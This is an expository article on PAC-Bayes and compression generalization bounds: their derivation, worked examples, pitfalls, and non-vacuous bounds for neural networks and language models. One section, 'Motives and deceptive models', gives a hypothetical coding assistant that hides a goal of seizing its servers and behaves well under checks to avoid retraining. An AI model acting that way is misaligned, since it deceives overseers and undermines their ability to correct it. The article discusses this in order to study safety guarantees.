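# PAC-Bayes and Compression Bounds as a Template for Safety Guarantees Based on a Prior

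## Background: risk, priors and description length

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well a rule learned from examples will do on new ones. Before training, the user chooses a weighting of all the models that training might produce. After training, the theorem combines this weighting with the model's error on the training examples to give an upper limit on its expected error on new examples, which holds with high probability. A compression bound is a PAC-Bayes bound whose weighting comes from a code for storing models, so among models with the same training error, the one that fits into the smallest file gets the lowest limit. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a notion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, and "Bayes" refers to the weighting, which resembles the prior probabilities of Bayesian statistics.

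Machine-learning researchers have used these bounds mostly to explain why large neural networks work on data they were not trained on. People concerned with AI safety also hope the bounds can provide a guarantee about a model's motives.

### Risk and the sample

A spam filter is a simple example of a model, a function that takes an e-mail and returns a label. A loss function scores each prediction. The usual choice for classification is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, models future e-mails as random draws from a probability distribution. The true risk $R(h)$ of a model $h$ is its expected loss on a fresh draw, so with the 0–1 loss it is the long-run error rate. Nobody can compute it because the distribution of future e-mails is unknown.

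The empirical risk $\hat R(h)$ is the average loss on a sample of $n$ labelled examples, and anyone who has the sample can compute it. To relate it to the risk on fresh examples, the basic theorems assume that all examples, sampled and fresh, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that they don't depend on one another and all come from the same fixed distribution. This assumption is strong. For example, it fails for a sample of last year's e-mails if spammers have since changed their methods, because new e-mails then come from a different distribution.

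For a single model picked before anyone looks at the sample, the two risks are close. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, implies that with probability at least $1-\eta$

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the failure probability, the chance of drawing a sample for which the inequality is false. With 10,000 examples and $\eta = 0.05$, the added term is 1.2 percentage points, which is why a held-out test set works.

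Training breaks the condition, since it searches through many models and keeps one because it fits the sample. As Alquier points out, the inequality does not cover a model that depends on the data. Suppose that 1,000 classifiers each label 100 e-mails by coin toss, so each has a true risk of 50%. The luckiest will typically get about 66 e-mails right, which gives it an empirical risk of about 34%, though its true risk is still 50%. Its empirical risk is misleading because the classifier was chosen for it. This problem is usually called overfitting, and the difference $R(h)-\hat R(h)$ is the generalization gap.

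Neural networks can overfit severely. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer to sort images of handwritten digits into two classes. With the true labels, it got 0.1% of the training images and 1.8% of the test images wrong. When they trained the same kind of network on random labels, it got 0.7% of the training images and 50.8% of the test images wrong. The empirical risk is nearly the same in both cases, so a useful bound must also depend on something else.

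One remedy is to correct for the number of candidates. If the search covers $M$ models, $\ln(M/\eta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\eta)$ in the formula. For the thousand coin-tossers, the correction adds 22 percentage points to the winner's 34%, and the resulting bound of 56% no longer implies that the winner beats chance. For a neural network, the correction is far too large. The digit network has 471,000 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, there are about $2^{15{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks, and with 55,000 training images the formula limits the error to about 975%. This bound is true but useless, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Such a bound is called "vacuous"; a non-vacuous bound beats the trivial value, such as an error of 100% or the loss of random guessing.

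### Priors and posteriors

Counting candidates treats them all alike. A prior, in the sense that PAC-Bayes theorems use, is a weighting $P(h)$ of the models that adds up to at most 1 and that somebody fixed before seeing the sample. With a prior the correction depends on the model: with probability at least $1-\eta$, every model $h$ satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\eta}}{2n}}.$$

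*PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) derives this inequality from elementary facts about probability. Equal weights of $1/M$ recover the correction based on the number of candidates. Unequal weights can make the correction much smaller for some models but larger for others, since the weights cannot sum to more than 1. Because the inequality holds for all models at once, it holds for whichever one training selects.

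In these theorems, a posterior is any distribution $Q$ over models that is chosen after seeing the sample. It need not follow from the prior by Bayes' rule, as it does in Bayesian statistics. Often $Q$ puts all its weight on the one trained network, but it can also spread its weight over networks whose parameters differ slightly. The general theorems bound the average risk over $Q$ and replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, a measure of how far $Q$ departs from $P$. When $Q$ puts all its weight on a single model $h$, the divergence equals $\ln(1/P(h))$. It can be far smaller when $Q$ is spread over many models that fit about equally well.

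### A code is a prior

Compression bounds use a code to define a sensible prior over neural networks. The code assigns each model $h$ a string of bits from which a decoder can rebuild the model exactly. The length of that string is the description length $L(h)$.

The code has to be prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 satisfy this. A decoder that receives 11010 can split it only as 110 followed by 10, so the codewords need no separators between them. In *IML Lecture 5*, Shalev-Shwartz gives the example of the set of all Python programs, which becomes prefix-free once each program ends with a special end symbol.

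Prefix-free codes obey the Kraft inequality:

$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1.$$

Shalev-Shwartz proves it by tossing a fair coin, recording the results as bits, and stopping as soon as they spell a codeword. The chance of stopping at a particular codeword of $L$ bits is $2^{-L}$. No run of tosses can stop at two codewords, because one would have to begin with the other, so these chances sum to at most 1. In the small example, they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

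So the weights $2^{-L(h)}$ form a legitimate prior. Conversely, any prior $P$ has a prefix-free code that gives each model $h$ $\log_2(1/P(h))$ bits, rounded up. A short description is therefore equivalent to a large prior weight, and each extra bit adds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to the numerator under the square root.

An ordinary compressed file does not mark its own end, so the code must also include the file's length. This adds very few bits compared with the file itself. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) suggests a flat 72 bits, enough for any file of realistic size. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) uses twice the base-2 logarithm of the length, which for a 350-kilobyte file adds 43 bits to nearly 2.9 million.

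The code must be fixed before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, someone could train a network, assign it the codeword 0, and claim a description length of one bit. The Kraft inequality would still hold, but the bound would not, because the prior defined by that code would depend on the sample. Anything the decoder is assumed to know in advance must also be fixed before the sample is drawn, as the network's architecture usually is.

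The Solomonoff prior takes this idea to its limit. It weights each model $h$ in proportion to $2^{-K(h)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(h)$ is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs $h$ and marks its own end. Ray Solomonoff devised the original version in the 1960s for predicting sequences of data. No algorithm can compute $K(h)$ in general, but the length of any program that outputs $h$ is an upper limit on it. A bound computed from the size of a real compressed file is therefore valid, but looser than the ideal one. Switching to another language changes $K(h)$ by at most the length of a translator between the two, though this can be a large change when the program is short.

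### Three meanings of "prior"

Discussions of safety guarantees use the word "prior" for things that behave very differently when they are wrong.

In a PAC-Bayes theorem, the prior is only a reference weighting. McAllester calls the guarantee "independent of any truth of the prior". Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains that the right model need not have been drawn from the prior or even be included in it, and that training need not use the prior. If the prior fits the training procedure badly, the bound becomes loose but still holds. The code that stores a network in 350 kilobytes gives it a prior weight of about $2^{-2{,}900{,}000}$, which is not an estimate of how believable the network is or how likely training was to find it.

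In Bayesian reasoning, a prior is a belief. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe it as encoding how likely one thinks each hypothesis is before observing any data. If that belief is mistaken, so are the conclusions that rest on it, and no theorem compensates by giving a looser bound.

A training process also has an inductive bias, a tendency to select some models over others that fit the data equally well. Wilson illustrates this with high-degree polynomials, many of which pass exactly through a given set of points on a straight line. If the training objective penalizes the coefficients of higher powers more heavily, training returns the straight line. In a neural network the bias is less explicit. It arises from the architecture and the optimizer together, and researchers have to discover it by experiment. In one experiment Wilson cites, guessing parameters at random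 until a network fit the data gave results competitive with ordinary training, which suggests that much of the bias does not come from the optimizer.

These meanings are easy to confuse. Zhou and colleagues combine all three when they describe the PAC-Bayes prior as an encoding of beliefs about which models training plausibly produces. Choosing a prior this way is sound advice for getting a tight bound, since a code that matches the tendencies of training will give short descriptions. But the proof does not depend on the beliefs being right, so a valid bound is not evidence that they are.

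### The bounds up to 2022

*Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025) traces the PAC-Bayes approach to a 1997 paper by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson and two papers by David McAllester from 1998 and 1999. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), McAllester wanted algorithms that could use prior knowledge and still carry a guarantee in every i.i.d. setting. A few years later, John Langford and Rich Caruana computed non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with only two hidden units.

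Dziugaite and Roy scaled that idea up to networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters. They defined a distribution of random perturbations around each trained network and adjusted it by gradient descent to minimize the bound. The resulting error bounds were between 16% and 22%, compared with a measured error of about 3%. They were the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more parameters than training examples. The bounds apply to a randomized network that draws new parameters from the distribution for every prediction. For the network that had learned random labels, the bound was correctly vacuous.

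Zhou and colleagues compressed an image classifier to an effective size of 350 kilobytes by pruning it and rounding its remaining parameters to a few shared values. This gave the first non-vacuous error bound for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The bound was 96.5%, while the pruned network's measured error was about 40%. They also showed that overfitted models are harder to compress. As pruning increased, networks trained on more heavily randomized labels lost their training accuracy sooner. Lotfi and colleagues obtained much smaller compressed networks by training them from the start in a low-dimensional subspace of their parameters.

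| Work | Task | Upper bound on error | Error of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Handwritten digits, 2 classes | 16–22% | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 46% | 90% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 11.6% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 10 classes | 58.2% | 90% |
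| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | about 94% | 99.9% |

Lotfi and colleagues also report a bound of 16.6% for CIFAR-10, which Wilson quotes as evidence of how tight the bounds can be. For that result, they trained the prior on one part of the data and computed the bound on the rest. This is legitimate, but they found that testing the prior on the rest gave a comparable guarantee. The 16.6% bound therefore comes mostly from an ordinary held-out test, and compression adds little.

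### Motives and deceptive models

All these numbers are upper bounds on an error rate. The safety question is about motive, meaning the goal that a model's behaviour serves, whether or not the model has feelings. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and knowing those reasons would help predict what each will do in untested situations.

A deceptive model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal, which it would act on in other circumstances. For example, a coding assistant whose goal is to gain control of the servers it runs on would write sound code while its developers are checking, because bad code would lead them to retrain it. Its loss on every example in the training sample could equal that of an assistant whose only goal is to write sound code.

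More testing of the same kind would not expose such a model, which is much of the appeal of computing a bound from a prior. The calculation requires no understanding of the network's internals, and the bound covers untried examples from the same distribution. The prior also seems the natural place to record that some models deserve less credence. For instance, if a hidden goal takes extra bits to describe, a code-based prior gives less weight to models that have one. But the hope of using the prior this way depends on it being a belief or a description of training, and the theorems hold precisely because they don't require it to be either.

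## How to derive a bound and compute it by hand

The proof of the compression bound starts with one fixed model and limits the chance that the sample makes it look much better than it is. It then gives every model a share of the total failure probability and adds up the shares.

### One fixed model

Suppose somebody picks a model $h$ before seeing the sample, and its loss always lies between 0 and 1. In the form that Alquier uses, Hoeffding's inequality states that for any number $\lambda > 0$

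$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{\lambda (R(h)-\hat R(h))}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_S$ is the average over all the samples of size $n$ that the distribution could produce. The exponential gives large gaps between the two risks a very large weight, so if the average is small, large gaps must be rare. Markov's inequality makes this exact. It states that a quantity that is never negative reaches $c$ times its average with probability at most $1/c$. Here it gives

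$$\Pr\left[R(h)-\hat R(h) > s\right] \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)-\lambda s}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = 4ns$, where it equals $e^{-2ns^2}$. Setting this equal to $\eta$ and solving for $s$ gives $s=\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)/(2n)}$, the term in the formula for a single model.

Only the sample is random here, while $R(h)$ is fixed but unknown. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, therefore recommends reading the result as a statement about the empirical risk, namely that it is unlikely to underestimate the true risk by more than $s$.

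### Sharing out the failure probability

Seldin describes $\eta$ as a "confidence budget" that the user can divide unevenly among the models. A model with prior weight $P(h)$ gets the share $\eta P(h)$. Putting this share in place of $\eta$ in the one-model result shows that, except with probability $\eta P(h)$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\eta P(h)}}{2n}}.$$

If $\eta$ is 5%, the small code with codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 gives the four models shares of 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and 0.625%. The model with the largest share has the tightest limit because its limit is allowed to fail most often.

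The last step is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the events depend on one another. The chance that any model exceeds its limit is therefore at most $\sum_h \eta P(h)$. Because the prior weights sum to at most 1, this is at most $\eta$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, then, all the limits hold together, including the limit for whichever model training selects. A code gives the weights $P(h)=2^{-L(h)}$, so that $\ln\frac{1}{\eta P(h)} = L(h)\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\eta}$, and the compression bound follows:

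$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\eta}}{2n}}.$$

The square root is the penalty for having selected the model on the sample.

### Three worked penalties

The sizes in the following examples come from *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026), which fine-tunes existing language models into safety classifiers. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. If the original model does not depend on the sample, the code only has to describe this change, called the update. The smallest update for one 32-layer model has one 2-bit number per layer and one 16-bit scale shared by all layers, for a total of 80 bits. More usual kinds of update took 800,000 bits or more.

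For 80 bits and $\eta = 0.05$, the numerator is $80 \times 0.693 + \ln 20 = 55.45 + 3.00 = 58.45$. With 792 examples, the denominator is $2 \times 792 = 1{,}584$. The quotient is 0.0369, and its square root is 0.19.

| Description length (bits) | Examples | Numerator | Numerator divided by $2n$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 792 | 58.45 | 0.0369 | 0.19 |
| 80 | 300,567 | 58.45 | 0.0000972 | 0.01 |
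| 800,000 | 300,567 | 554,521 | 0.922 | 0.96 |

If each classifier gets 10% of its sample wrong, the bound on its true error is 29% in the first case, 11% in the second, and a vacuous 106% in the third. Even with no errors on the sample, the third bound would be 96%, which is worse than the 50% error expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

For long descriptions the term $\ln(1/\eta)$ hardly matters, and the penalty is close to $0.59\sqrt{L/n}$, where $L/n$ is the number of bits per example. At 2.9 bits per example the penalty reaches 100 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 35 examples per bit, so the 800,000-bit update would need about 28 million examples. Lowering the failure probability $\eta$ has a much smaller effect: going from 5% to one in a million raises the first penalty only from 0.19 to 0.21.

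These figures assume that every update the decoder might receive has the same length. Codewords of equal length are automatically prefix-free. If the length can vary, the code must also mark where each update ends. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) shows that $L+2\log_2 L+1$ bits always suffice. There are at most $2^L$ files of $L$ bits, so their weights sum to at most

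$$\sum_{L=1}^{\infty} 2^L \cdot 2^{-(L+2\log_2 L+1)} = \sum_{L=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2L^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{12} \approx 0.82,$$

which satisfies the Kraft inequality. This would make 94 bits out of 80. Lamb and colleagues use a more economical way of recording the length, which makes 91 and raises the first penalty from 0.192 to 0.204.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, point out that the description length drops out of the bound if the choice of model does not depend on the evaluation sample, as in an ordinary held-out test. With 792 held-out examples, the penalty would be 0.04 instead of 0.19. The advantage of the compression bound is that the same 792 examples can also be used for training.

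### The general bound

The union bound works for models that one can list, each with a positive weight. A prior over real-valued parameters, such as a bell curve, gives every individual network a weight of zero, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ is infinite. The general PAC-Bayes bound avoids this difficulty by limiting the average risk over a posterior $Q$. Its penalty contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a list of models is

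$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if $Q$ equals $P$. Seldin splits it into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}-\sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{1}{Q(h)}.$$

With a code-based prior, the divergence is the average description length times $\ln 2$, minus the entropy of $Q$, which measures how widely $Q$ spreads its weight. Suppose that 1,024 updates of 80 bits each fit the sample equally well. A posterior concentrated on one of them has a divergence of $80\ln 2$. A posterior spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of $10\ln 2$, so its divergence is only $70\ln 2$. The divergence is smaller because the second posterior does not use the sample to choose among the 1,024 updates.

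The same effect appears with real-valued parameters, where specifying a parameter more precisely increases the penalty. Let the prior for one parameter be a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the posterior be a narrower one centred on 1. By Alquier's formula, the divergence between them is 2.3 (3.3 bits) if the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1, and 4.6 (6.6 bits) if it is 0.01. In a network these divergences add up over all the parameters, so the penalty is lower for a network that still works when its parameters are slightly perturbed. This is why Dziugaite and Roy used random perturbations as large as the network would tolerate.

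The proof replaces the union bound with the change-of-measure inequality, which holds for any function $f$ of the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[e^{f(h)}\right].$$

To derive it, write $f(h)$ as $\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)} + \ln\left(e^{f(h)}\frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}\right)$ and average over $Q$. The average of the first term is the divergence. For the second, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average of $e^{f(h)}\frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}$ over $Q$ equals the average of $e^{f(h)}$ over $P$. The inequality is not specific to learning, but it is useful there because it replaces an average over $Q$, which depends on the sample, with an average over $P$, which does not.

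Now let $f(h)=\lambda(R(h)-\hat R(h))$. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each model separately, so it also holds on average over the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[e^{\lambda(R(h)-\hat R(h))}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}.$$

The order of the two averages does not matter, because $P$ is the same for every sample. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\eta$ the inner average is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}/\eta$. Substituting this into the change-of-measure inequality and dividing by $\lambda$ gives, for all posteriors at once,

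$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[\hat R(h)] + \frac{\lambda}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{1}{\eta}}{\lambda}.$$

The best $\lambda$ would turn the last two terms into $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\eta))/(2n)}$, which equals the compression penalty when the posterior is concentrated on a single model. However, the proof requires $\lambda$ to be fixed in advance, and the best $\lambda$ depends on the divergence, which is known only after training. Alquier therefore fixes a list of $K$ candidate values, replaces $\ln(1/\eta)$ with $\ln(K/\eta)$, and uses the value that gives the lowest bound.

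### The Seeger and Catoni forms

The square-root penalty is the same whatever the empirical risk, so the bound is looser than it needs to be when the risk is low. If a model's true error rate is 1%, its empirical error rate varies much less from sample to sample than it would if the true rate were 50%.

The gain is easiest to see for a model that makes no mistakes on the sample. A fixed model with true error rate $R$ gets $n$ independent examples right with probability $(1-R)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nR}$. From here *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) shares out the failure probability by description length, as before, and obtains

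$$R(h) \le \frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\eta}}{n}.$$

For 80 bits and 792 examples this is 7.4%, against 19.2% from the square-root formula. With 300,567 examples it is 0.02%, against 1%.

Seeger's form extends this improvement to every empirical risk. It measures the gap between two error rates $q$ and $p$ by the divergence between two biased coins,

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

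Write $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ for the true and empirical risks averaged over $Q$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every posterior satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\eta}}{n}.$$

The bound is the largest value of $R(Q)$ for which this holds. It can be found by trial and error with a pocket calculator, since no formula gives it directly. For the 80-bit update and 792 examples, the right-hand side is 0.0789. If the empirical risk is 10%, a true risk of 25% gives a divergence of 0.0725, which is within this limit, and 26% gives 0.0806, which exceeds it. A few more trials lead to 25.8%.

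Seldin also gives an explicit approximation, which is never tighter than the exact solution and can be much looser. With $B=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\eta)$,

$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat R(Q)B}{n}}+\frac{2B}{n}.$$

In the example above, this formula gives 38%, which is worse than even the 29% from the square-root formula, so it can't replace trial and error. It does show why a low empirical risk helps, because as that risk approaches zero, the middle term vanishes and the penalty shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

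Catoni's form keeps the parameter $\lambda$. For any value fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\eta$, every posterior satisfies

$$R(Q)\le\frac{1-\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda\hat R(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{1}{\eta}}{n}\right)}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}.$$

This bound lacks Seeger's extra $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term, but how tight it is depends on the guess at $\lambda$. The following bounds are for the 80-bit update with 792 examples at $\eta=0.05$.

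| Empirical risk | Square-root form | Seeger's form | Catoni's form with $\lambda=n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% |
| 10% | 29.2% | 25.8% | 25.2% |
| 50% | 69.2% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

The tighter forms help a lot when the model fits the sample almost perfectly, but barely help when it does little better than chance. The choice $\lambda=n$ is a good guess at an empirical risk of 10%, where Catoni's form gives the tightest bound by a small margin, but a poor guess at zero empirical risk. Catoni's form is also convenient for designing a posterior, because the best posterior for a given $\lambda$ simply weights each model $h$ in proportion to $P(h)e^{-\lambda\hat R(h)}$.

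Lamb and colleagues use a newer version of Catoni's form that replaces $\ln\frac{1}{\eta}$ with $\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\eta}$ and holds for all $\lambda$ at once, so the user can pick the best $\lambda$ after seeing the data. Lamb and colleagues show that this is equivalent to solving Seeger's inequality, so the two forms now differ mainly in the arithmetic. For a single model and the 0–1 loss, *Bound to Disagree* (2026) computes the exact binomial probability of so few errors instead of approximating it. With no errors in 792 examples, this gives a bound of 7.1%.

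### Any prior and any way of choosing the model

The proofs use only two facts about the prior: its weights sum to at most 1, and they do not depend on the sample. The proofs make no assumption about how the model was chosen.

A badly chosen prior therefore makes the bound looser but not false. Suppose an inefficient code needs 10,000 bits for an update that a better code stores in 80. With 792 examples, the penalty rises from 0.19 to 2.09, which makes the bound useless. With 300,567 examples, the 10,000-bit code's penalty is only 0.11, and the bound may still be informative. A prior that gave the shortest codewords to the most complicated models would be equally valid, but it would rarely give a useful bound.

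The model can likewise be chosen in any way, because the limits for all models hold at once on all but a fraction $\eta$ of samples. On those samples, they hold even if an adversary studies the sample and deliberately picks the model with the most misleading empirical risk. Zhu and colleagues use this freedom to train a large update by reinforcement learning, without regard to its size, and then train a tiny update, with as little as one adjustable number, to imitate the result. Only the tiny update counts towards the description length, because the bound depends only on the final model.

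For the same reason, the bound doesn't show what gradient descent favours. One training procedure might nearly always return models with short descriptions, and another might do so once in a million runs, but if both return the same model on the same sample, the bound is the same. To learn what each procedure tends to return, we have to run it many times and look at the results. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that the solutions many machine-learning methods find on real data are highly compressible, and attributes this to a bias towards simple functions. If this empirical claim about training were wrong, most compression bounds would be vacuous but still true. A guarantee that used the prior to judge which model training had probably produced would need the prior to be accurate, which is a much stronger requirement.

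### Mistakes that invalidate a bound

A loose bound is at least true. The following mistakes can produce a low number that is not a bound at all.

One mistake is to tune the prior or the code on the sample. The one-model inequality holds for a share $\eta P(h)$ only if that share is the same for every sample. Inventing a short codeword for the trained network clearly violates this condition. Trying several widths for a bell-curve prior and reporting the one with the lowest bound is a subtler violation. The condition can also fail when the network is a small update to an original model that was itself trained on the sample. Lamb and colleagues count the original model as part of the decoder, so it must be independent of the sample too, which can be hard to check for a language model trained on much of the internet.

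Data can shape the prior without invalidating the bound. The user can fix a list of candidate priors beforehand and divide the failure probability among them, or build the prior on one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. Alquier also describes a theorem by Dziugaite and Roy that adds some terms to the bound and allows a prior computed from the whole sample, if replacing any one example would barely change the distribution of priors the computation produces.

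Another mistake is to leave configuration choices out of the description. If somebody tries $K$ configurations and keeps the best, recording which one it was takes $\log_2 K$ bits, rounded up. Lamb and colleagues add 1 bit for a choice between two levels of rounding and 3 bits for a choice among five. Even a search over a million random seeds adds only 20 bits, which raises the first worked penalty from 0.19 to 0.21. Leaving these bits out can produce a false bound. The luckiest of the thousand coin-tossing classifiers had an empirical risk of 34% on 100 e-mails. Someone who forgot the other 999 would add the one-model penalty of 12 points and report a bound of 46%, better than chance, for a classifier whose true risk is 50%.

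Dependent examples make the sample look larger than it is. Suppose the 792 examples were eight nearly identical exchanges from each of 99 conversations. The sample would then hold little more information than 99 independent examples, for which the penalty is 0.54 instead of 0.19. The bound also requires future examples to come from the same distribution as the sample.

It is also a mistake to apply the bound to any model other than the one the decoder rebuilds. The empirical risk in the formula must be that model's too. If a developer compresses a network to compute the bound but deploys the original, the bound does not cover the deployed network. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, make this objection to the compression bounds for language models. They argue that the difference between the original and compressed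 models is generally not controlled, so a tight bound for one need not imply anything useful about the other.

Finally, the loss must have a known upper limit. If it ranges from 0 to $C$ instead of 0 to 1, the square-root penalty is $C$ times as large. If it has no limit, the formula does not apply, because a rare and enormous loss may be missing from the sample. Suppose a model has a loss of 0 on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000 and a loss of 1,000,000 on the remaining one. Its true risk is 100, but a sample of 792 examples will miss the bad input 92% of the time and give an empirical risk of 0. The usual loss for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text, has no upper limit, so it must be modified before any of these formulas apply.

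## How to get an informative bound for a language model

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The usual loss is the log loss, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 bits if the model was certain and right, 1 bit if $p$ was one half, and about 10 bits if $p$ was one in a thousand. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Assigning them all the same probability gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound on the loss is informative only if it is below 15.62 bits.

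The compression bound does not apply to a language model as it stands, because log loss has no upper limit, the tokens in a text depend on one another, and millions or billions of parameters make the description length enormous. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) overcame these obstacles in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* and computed the first non-vacuous bounds for such models. Later papers treated the loss the same way but found better ways to handle the tokens and the parameters.

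### Capping the loss

Prediction smoothing mixes the model's probabilities with a small share of even guessing. If $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, the smoothed model gives each token the probability

$$p_s=(1-\alpha)\,p+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

No token now gets less than $\alpha/V$, so the loss cannot exceed $\log_2(V/\alpha)$. The distance between the smallest and the largest possible loss is

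$$\Delta=\log_2\left(1+\frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right),$$

and the penalty is proportional to it.

For GPT-2's vocabulary and $\alpha=0.1$, the range $\Delta$ is 18.8 bits, and smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. With $\alpha=0.01$, smoothing adds almost nothing to the loss, but the range grows to 22.2 bits. The best $\alpha$ depends on the size of the rest of the penalty. Since $\alpha$ counts as part of the model's description, the user can choose it after training.

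### Documents as examples

The tokens within a document are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues counted each document as one example, whose loss is the average over its tokens. The documents in a training set can plausibly be treated as independent draws.

This makes the sample small. With a loss range of 18.8 bits, keeping the penalty below 5 bits per token means describing the model in at most about a fifth of a bit per document. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* notes that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so rounding the parameters alone doesn't compress the model nearly enough.

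The solution was a method called SubLoRA, which restricts training from the start to models with short descriptions. It combines two ways of saving parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) writes the change to a large matrix of parameters as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, thin matrices of width 4 hold 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Subspace training, which the same group had used on image classifiers, then computes all the entries of the thin matrices from a still shorter list of numbers $w$. In symbols, the parameters are

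$$\theta=\theta_0+\mathrm{LoRA}(Pw),$$

where $\theta_0$ is a random starting point and $P$ is a random projection matrix. The decoder can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from a fixed random seed, so the description only has to contain $w$ and a few bits for the settings. Near the end of training, the method rounds $w$ to a small number of levels and stores the result with arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common values.

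Computing the empirical risk on all of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with 9 billion tokens, would have taken eight graphics processors three days. Computing it on a random subset of 10,000 documents took one processor 45 minutes. Using the subset adds a sampling-error penalty of about 0.23 bits per token, at a failure probability of 5% and a range of 18.8 bits.

The bounds for the smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) were as follows. The top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is wrong.

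| Form of the model | Bound on log loss (bits per token) | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 96.41% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 100% |
| Subspace training only | 14.59 | 96.52% |
| Ordinary training, then rounding and coding | 70.76 | 100% |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 99.99% |

A loss of 12.12 bits corresponds to choosing evenly among about 4,500 tokens. The SubLoRA model accordingly produced bad text, which strung together common words and punctuation marks without grammar. A model can get an informative bound even without learning word order. Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within every training sequence, so that a model could learn only which words occur together. The bound on log loss got worse but remained non-vacuous.

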